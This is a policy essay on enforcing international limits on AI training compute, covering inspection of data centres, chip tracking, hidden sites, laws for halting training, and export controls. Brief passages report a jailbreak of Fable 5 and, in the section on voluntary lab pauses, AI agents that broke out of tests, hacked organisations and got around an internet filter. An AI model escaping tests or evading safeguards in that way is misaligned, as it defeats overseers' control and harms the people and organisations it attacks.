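Nuclear inspectors have usually monitored known sites well but struggled to find unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect AI inspectors to have the same trouble. They divide enforcing a limit on AI chips into three tasks: making sure known data centres follow the rules, tracking new chips until they reach one, and finding chips that are anywhere else. They think the first two tasks would remain manageable even under a very strict limit, but the third would not.

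Both authors belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that wants governments to take extreme risks from AI more seriously, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. They also found that existing plans pay less attention to the hardest task, which is dealing with hidden sites. The eight proposals they compared contain 15 kinds of measure for known data centres, 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden sites.

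### How quickly could a site break the rules?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because governments can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

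How much these numbers demand of inspectors depends on how long an illegal run would take:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 working at 40% of its maximum performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. For 10,000 of them:

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
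|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |

Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic and higher chip utilization, so their training times are about 60% shorter. By their figures, 16 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

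The IAEA's traditional goal is to detect missing plutonium within a month. In that time, a data centre with 10,000 chips could finish ten illegal runs. Monthly visits would therefore be of little use, and the draft calls for continuous monitoring. A single run just over the limit would not be alarming today, since anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as much computation, but the same amount of computation could produce more worrying models in a few years.

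The difficulty of the search depends heavily on where governments set the threshold, as the last column of the table shows. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips could never reach that in practice, so inspectors would only have to look for very large sites. But such a ban would permit training runs 250 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. The draft's much lower limit is more cautious, but it makes the search far harder.

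### Checking known data centres

The United States has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI inspectors could work in data centres in the same way. They could count the chips, and cameras could show whether anyone had moved or rewired them. But an inspector standing next to a rack can't see whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

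One fairly simple remedy is to slow down the connections between chips. With the training methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. If inspectors allowed only slow cables, the operator could still serve customers but could do hardly any large-scale training. This would stop working if researchers found a good way to train over slow connections, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on such methods.

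The other technical methods leave the chips' fast connections in place and are meant to show what the chips have been doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the work the operator had declared. Sensors would measure electricity use and other physical signs of activity. Mechanisms built into the chips would record what they ran.

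The sensors would support a kind of bookkeeping that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting:

unexplained computing = estimated total − declared work

Accounting for computation has the same weakness as plutonium accounting at the Rokkasho plant. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ useful operations in 90 days. If inspectors estimate the total to within 1%, they could still be off by about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or three times what the draft allows in a single run. At a data centre with 1,000 chips, a 1% error would be only about 3% of the limit. Accounting would therefore work best at small sites, and the largest would need a second method.

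*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. Software in the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights were produced. Inspectors could then start from one snapshot, repeat a short stretch of the training with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. They would have to allow for small differences, because the same calculation on the same kind of chip doesn't always give exactly the same result.

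Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat everything. Suppose a forbidden run takes up 10% of a data centre's computing, and they check 30 snapshots from random chips at random times. The chance that at least one comes from the forbidden run is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only about 0.3% of the computing that 100,000 chips can do in 90 days. Inspectors would need about 930 snapshots to have a 95% chance of capturing it in at least one, which is still feasible if software does most of the checking. The calculation assumes that the owner hasn't tampered with the chips and that a snapshot from a forbidden run would stand out.

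Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including a 2025 report in which Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford also proposed combining inspectors and cameras with checks on and off the chip. These methods are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Which chips are there and whether anyone has moved them | Nuclear inspectors already use both |
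| Slow connections | Whether the chips are able to do large training runs | Workable with today's training methods |
| Power and other sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Power meters exist, but not a reliable way to turn their readings into an amount of computing |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged | Some designs could fit existing chips, but the analysis is an unsolved problem |
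| Mechanisms in the chips | What each chip ran | Some security features are common, but a state could probably get around them |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the developer's account is true | A design that still needs secure computers both sides trust, and tests for faked data |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every technical problem they identified. But they warn that people could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress, and that nobody has yet built or seriously tested many of the devices. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought secure mechanisms in chips were two to five years away. Owners would then have to replace or modify their existing chips.

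Koopmanschap and Barten are nevertheless optimistic about known sites, because inspectors who can't tell what the chips are doing can resort to having them switched off and checking that they stay off. The draft agreement requires this. It would prevent training, but it would also stop the permitted uses, and owners who make money from those uses would resist. Switching off the chips also requires the host government's cooperation, and a government could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. The inspectors would know at once that something was wrong, but with 10,000 chips the government could finish a training run at the limit in three days.

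### Counting the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million chips, or about 22%

Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of these to China and the other 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of them too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

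Knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is. Epoch has traced only about 15% of the chips, or roughly three million, to specific buildings. It looked only for large data centres that it could confirm from public sources, so a government that could demand records would probably do much better.

At Rokkasho, a measurement error of 1% would amount to ten significant quantities of plutonium a year. There is no agreed significant quantity for chips. If it were 1,000 chips, enough to reach the draft's limit in about a month, a million missing chips would be 1,000 significant quantities, and 4.5 million would be 4,500. By this measure, the world's chip accounts are much less accurate than those of a large plutonium plant.

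But they should be easier to repair. Chips are whole objects that inspectors can count, like fuel assemblies at an ordinary reactor. The gap exists because outsiders haven't seen all the sales records, and governments could order companies to hand them over. Complete production records from the chip factories would also help, as the enrichment plant's records did in South Africa.

Missing chips also become less of a problem with age, since most last only a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for many decades. If an agreement prevented new chips from disappearing, the hidden stock would gradually wear out. This would help less if better algorithms let the old chips do more in the meantime.

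### Following new chips from the factory

A handful of companies control the main steps in making advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and also dominates the packaging that joins each processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory in quantity. According to Scher and colleagues, perhaps two or three plants in the world operate the type of production line that makes most AI chips. Centrifuge production is harder for nuclear inspectors to monitor because ordinary machine shops can make parts.

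Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and sale until it is installed in a monitored data centre. Each country would create a register of the type, number and location of its chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to announce any transfer two weeks in advance. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had confirmed that they were destroyed, because somebody might otherwise repair and use them.

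A factory that refused to let inspectors track its chips would have to stop making them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes the second task manageable, since governments could if necessary halt all production at the few plants that matter. They don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. A secret factory would be more feasible if less advanced chips became good enough for dangerous training, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

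Scher and colleagues' argument depends on China's cooperation, because China has its own chip industry, which they describe as emerging. Its government would have to let foreigners count the chips its factories make.

### What satellites can find

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. The building can be small, about 2,000 square metres, so its cooling towers or large chillers look out of place. A site a tenth of that size needs only the kind of cooling equipment that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. On this basis, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above about 10 MW but are much less likely to find smaller ones.

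The evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Even a classifier that detects half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the study does not show where in that range detection begins to fail.

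Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study doesn't establish the smallest site a satellite can find. Intelligence agencies may do better, because they have sharper images and can combine them with other information. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. All of them worry that a site with 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month and that satellites might not distinguish it from a supermarket.

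These estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a site with even 100,000 chips, though they think it would be hard to keep secret.

Some people have suggested that states might hide data centres under the sea. A few companies have already placed servers on the seabed for commercial reasons. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a rich state could in principle train a frontier model there, but only at great cost and with long delays. They consider this a much less likely way to cheat than using a site on land. Other countries would be most likely to notice such a project during construction and maintenance. Teague and colleagues still recommend that intelligence agencies watch for underwater projects, because the risk isn't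 zero.

### Power records and surprise visits

Most offices use less electricity at night, but a data centre's demand stays high around the clock. An electricity company can therefore pick out a steady load of 10 MW in its records. It can't tell from the load alone whether the customer is training AI, since aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners have similar demand. Officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using up to 500 MW.

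A smaller project could be in too many places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which its authors considered a likely undercount. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s, was 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses draw that much power. Foreign inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government running a secret project would be unlikely to allow.

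Combining detection methods makes a secret site easier to find. If satellites, power records and sales records each had a 50% chance of revealing a site, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But a government that hides a site will probably try to hide it from all three, so their failures are likely to be related, which would make the chance of missing it higher than one in eight.

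Inspectors would eventually have to go inside suspected sites. They would recognise a large data centre immediately, but the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If satellite images and power records left 500 suspicious buildings, inspectors choosing at random would have a 4% chance each year of picking the right one, and they would need a tip to do much better.

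Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could also apparently block a challenge inspection of its own territory, because inspections need the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of those two countries. Challenge inspections are much harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet no member is known to have requested one. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both countries keep using their own satellites and spies, and by forbidding each to interfere with the other's.

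The draft's timetable for finding existing chips is also ambitious. Authorities would find and start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Most of these deadlines fall just before a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the draft's training times. A government might meet these deadlines for its own companies, because it can demand sales records and send in the police. Another country would find it much harder to check that the government had included its own secret sites.

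### People who might talk

Much of what outsiders learned about the weapons programmes of Iraq and the Soviet Union came from defectors and other insiders. A large AI project would also need many people, including researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and the staff of chip suppliers. The draft would protect any of them who reported a violation, cancel secrecy clauses in their contracts and offer asylum to their families.

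*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying informants as well. Scher, who also led the writing of the draft agreement, cites an American programme for reporting financial crime that gives informants 10% to 30% of the money the government collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The size of a project makes a large difference. Suppose each insider has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody does is:

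1 − 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of insiders

If each insider independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92% with 500 insiders but only about 10% with 20. The 0.5% figure may be far too high for a dictatorship. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, operated for about 16 years before a defector revealed its scale, partly because many employees knew only part of what it did and the state made it very hard to leave.

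Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, since they require no new technology. But they think it is unclear how well these programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a secret project and how loyal they are. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project that relied on such systems could have fewer researchers who might report it.

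Inspectors could also interview researchers who haven't come forward. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. Because there are so few experts, inspectors could track where they work and, if several suddenly left their jobs, ask why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which was part of the reason he guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

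Interviewers would struggle to tell which researchers were lying. Scher notes that scientists have not shown polygraph tests to be reliable for screening. If 20 of 5,000 researchers secretly worked on a forbidden project, a test that flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest people would flag 16 of the 20, along with 498 honest researchers.

liars flagged: 20 × 0.80 = 16

honest people flagged: 4,980 × 0.10 = 498

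Only about 3% of the people the test flagged would be guilty. Investigators might still use a positive result as a reason to look further, but 498 innocent people would come under suspicion.

### When fewer chips are enough

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued:

chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

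A job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 after two years, 120 after four and 14 after six. Satellites could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but might well miss one with 1,100, and anyone could legally keep 14 chips without monitoring.

Governments could lower the thresholds every year. But after four years of such progress, a run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ does now, and 16 chips could finish it in about three weeks. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers and think it would be wrong to try.

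Progress may also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might have little warning of the next jump.

To slow this progress, the draft would restrict work on making general-purpose training much more efficient, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here.

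Forbidden research would be even harder to detect than hidden data centres. Scher cites a study of the algorithms behind two major models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

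But small experiments may not be enough. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in large training runs, and some of the most important ones show their full value only at that scale. A secret team would need either a larger cluster, which other countries might find, or a lot of confidence in ideas it had tested only in small experiments. Experts disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would slow research.

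Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, some of which aren't ready to use and may turn out to be undesirable. At companies with legitimate AI work, auditors could work on site full-time and software could search the code for forbidden methods. Inspectors could test the models that companies were still allowed to train. If a model performed much better than its declared algorithms and training compute could explain, somebody had probably done secret research. Inspectors caught North Korea's false plutonium declaration in a similar way. But the test would catch only people who used their discoveries in a model that inspectors could examine.

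Research limits could slow progress a good deal even if inspectors caught few offenders, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold drop in the number of chips needed would take 21 years at 10% of the effort, instead of about two. Progress would probably slow less than that, since the remaining researchers might pursue the most promising ideas and use AI systems to help them.

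Nobody has settled which research an agreement would forbid, and Scher deliberately leaves the question open. Koopmanschap and Barten say researchers still need to measure how much such bans would slow the decline in the computing power needed to violate an agreement.

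## How can a government stop an AI laboratory on its own territory?

A government that finds a forbidden AI project inside its own borders can enter the building without another country's permission, but it needs a law that makes the work illegal and lets officials stop it. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a law for training AI models.

### How weapons treaties reach private companies

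Weapons treaties bind governments, which then have to bind their own companies and citizens. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make it a crime to violate the treaty's prohibitions, both on their territory and by their citizens abroad. Each must also appoint a national authority to collect declarations from chemical plants and deal with the OPCW, which oversees the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires members to enforce its prohibitions at home, but in vaguer terms. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 applies even to states that have joined neither treaty, and requires them to account for and guard dangerous materials and to control their borders.

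The American law that carries out the chemical treaty allows a life sentence for violations, and officials can get a search warrant if a company turns inspectors away. Japan's parliament did not ban making sarin until April 1995, a month after Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo underground.

Nuclear law is stricter, because a company needs a licence before it may run a reactor. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission did not have to show that an accident was about to happen, and the plant stayed shut until the owner could show that it would run it safely, which took about two years.

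A law for stopping AI projects would need the same parts. Companies would have to report large training runs, since officials can't halt a run they don't know about. Inspectors would need the right to enter facilities to check the reports and confirm that a halted run had stopped. Someone would need the power to order the halt. Penalties would have to be too severe for a rich company to treat as a business expense.

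### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

The American government showed in June 2026 how much it could do without such a law. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of partners who defend software against attack. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

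The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so within hours it cut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less serious problem, in which the model identified some software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws,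 and every model tested could write the same code. The government has not published its evidence.

The legal basis was also disputed. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

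American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user only sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers. Rozenshtein finds the government's claim to authority plausible, partly because some answers might count as controlled technology. But he points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

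The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

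The government had taken a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. It could do this because Anthropic obeyed and controlled the servers that ran the models. But the order did not require Anthropic to stop training or to delete the weights. It also would not have covered a secret project with only American staff and no foreign users.

Officials also got results without issuing an order. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to making the arrangement permanent. Such requests work on a company that wants good relations with the government, but the managers of a rogue project would have given up on good relations.

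### What present laws can stop

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or as soon as the developer knows it will. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would have little power over a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it to itself.

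American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final one does not. Illinois has added safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under these laws, officials learn more about law-abiding companies and can fine careless ones, but they cannot halt a training run.

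In the White House Accord, signed on 29 September 2026, six technology companies promised to monitor their models during training as well as after release, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and to have a board committee oversee both. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding". It may still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

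In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government stronger powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would apply only to systems that companies offer to others. These tests suit a bill about commercial products, but they would exclude a secret project with no customers.

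A company that defied an emergency order under the bill would pay up to $20 million a day. Over a 90-day training run:

90 × $20 million = $1.8 billion

Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The fine would be about 0.2% of that, so a company of that size might pay it if it thought the finished model would put it far ahead of everyone else.

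The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would create a federal AI department and forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune models above 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless violations.

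| Law or proposal | What officials would learn | Could they stop a release? | Could they stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Which models are very large, and how they perform in tests | Yes | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Safety plans and incidents, plus audits in Illinois | No | No |
| White House Accord | What companies choose to share | No | No |
| Export order of June 2026 | Nothing new | Yes, if courts accepted it | Only by keeping foreign staff away from the model |
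| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incidents, within 15 days | Yes, once the system earns enough | Not for a model with no customers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Depends on the new department's rules | Yes | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations |

Neither bill has become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump has threatened to veto legislation they lead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). His executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, though ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence from Anthropic. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so they would need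 about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

A narrower law on reporting incidents is more likely to pass. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's AI task force, said in October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

### When laboratories stopped themselves

AI companies halted some of their own work several times in 2026. Most of the details below come from their own announcements.

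| What stopped | Who noticed the problem | How long | Who could check the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models, August | Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Outside groups studied the attack, but only OpenAI reported on the pause |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier training exercises, August | Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations in tests since April | Several weeks | Only Anthropic |
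| OpenAI: training and tool use by its most capable models, September | OpenAI, after an agent got around an internet filter | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic: training of its next model, announced 30 November | Anthropic made the decision itself | At least six weeks | Only Anthropic |

These pauses are good evidence that a large laboratory can interrupt training without ruining itself, but weaker evidence that governments can leave the decision to laboratories. In the July attack, the victim went public four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins about three months after the first one. A developer with 10,000 H100s could finish five training runs, each at the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, before a report due within 15 days arrived.

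The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the July attack that helped prompt it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test while using an unreleased model.

Each company also chose what to stop and when to restart. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. That would help outsiders check a future pause, but the companies could withdraw that access, and managers who were deliberately breaking a law would have no reason to offer it.

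Voluntary pauses also carry legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. Companies that stopped because the law required it would have a much better defence than companies that agreed with each other to slow down.

### Objections to a power to halt

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts. Large developers can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than new ones. Regulators can also grow too close to an industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the agency in 1974, partly because critics thought it too lenient.

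A high threshold addresses much of this worry because it exempts small companies. A thousand H100s would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and few start-ups have that many chips. The Kill Switch Act's revenue test also protects small businesses, but it exempts a secret project too, whereas a compute threshold would cover any project that crossed it, whatever its revenue.

Others fear that the United States would lose its lead over China. This is a serious objection to a general pause like the one in the superintelligence bill, if Chinese laboratories carried on. The objection is much weaker when the government halts a single laboratory that has broken the law, since its American competitors could keep working. Still, the government wanted to end the Anthropic dispute quickly, and Rozenshtein suggests this was partly because a long ban might have reduced confidence in the American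 industry.

A company might also move abroad, much as Khan's network put workshops in countries with weak export laws. It would have trouble moving a data centre, but it could copy the weights in minutes. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls, so sending them abroad without a licence could be a crime. A government can also follow the European approach and apply its rules to any model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. These measures would not stop researchers from leaving with what they know, and harsh controls might even encourage them to go. Rozenshtein warns that restricting access to weights would shut out the foreign staff American laboratories depend on.

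The June order is the best evidence for the last objection, that officials would abuse emergency powers. The government sent the order privately, without giving specific reasons, to Anthropic, a company it was already in a dispute with. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, welcomed the new order. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about capable models in general, but it doesn't explain why only Anthropic received an order.

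Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a process for such orders. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts. A company that expects such orders has an interest in limiting them, but nuclear regulators already work under similar limits. They can shut down a reactor immediately, and the owner can demand a hearing afterwards.

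Stopping the project first and holding the court hearing afterward would also suit AI, because a hearing might take longer than the training run. The law could make an emergency order expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it. A wrongly accused company would then lose about as much time as OpenAI gave up voluntarily in August.

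## How could states stop an AI project in another country?

A government can send police to a data centre on its own territory, but not to one abroad. To stop a foreign project, it has to change the host government's mind, keep chips from reaching the project, or damage it.

How hard a project is to stop depends largely on which country hosts it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped frontier development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If the two countries acted together, they would therefore mainly have to restrain much weaker countries. Without an agreement, they would have to restrain each other, which is harder and is the case that most of the published debate is about.

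### Persuasion and sanctions

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This kind of bargain has a small precedent. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Chinese equipment from its data centres under American pressure, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 wasn't building anything forbidden, but it gave up a lot to keep its access to American technology.

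The draft relies on economic sanctions and visa bans against countries that refuse. In the nuclear cases, the threat of sanctions worked mostly on dependent states that had not yet started a weapons program, so a coalition should announce its penalties early.

China is much harder to sanction because it can retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. The next month China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. By November both governments had suspended their new measures for a year.

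### Denying chips and the tools to make them

The United States already restricts the supply of AI chips to foreign developers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the high-speed memory that AI processors need. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines for printing circuits.

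American policy has since become less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and that summer it allowed them again. In May 2025 it also dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications to sell China the H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. It limited the volume to half of what Nvidia sells to American customers and required the chips to be tested in the United States first. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

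These rules are meant to preserve an American lead, so they allow sales that a treaty against dangerous AI would have to stop or monitor. They still provide the best evidence of how well governments can control chips. The table lists four known cases of evasion, though prosecutors have not proved all of the allegations in court.

| Case | Scale | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Texas smuggling ring, made public in December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | False labels and shipping papers |
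| Three men charged in Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use them |
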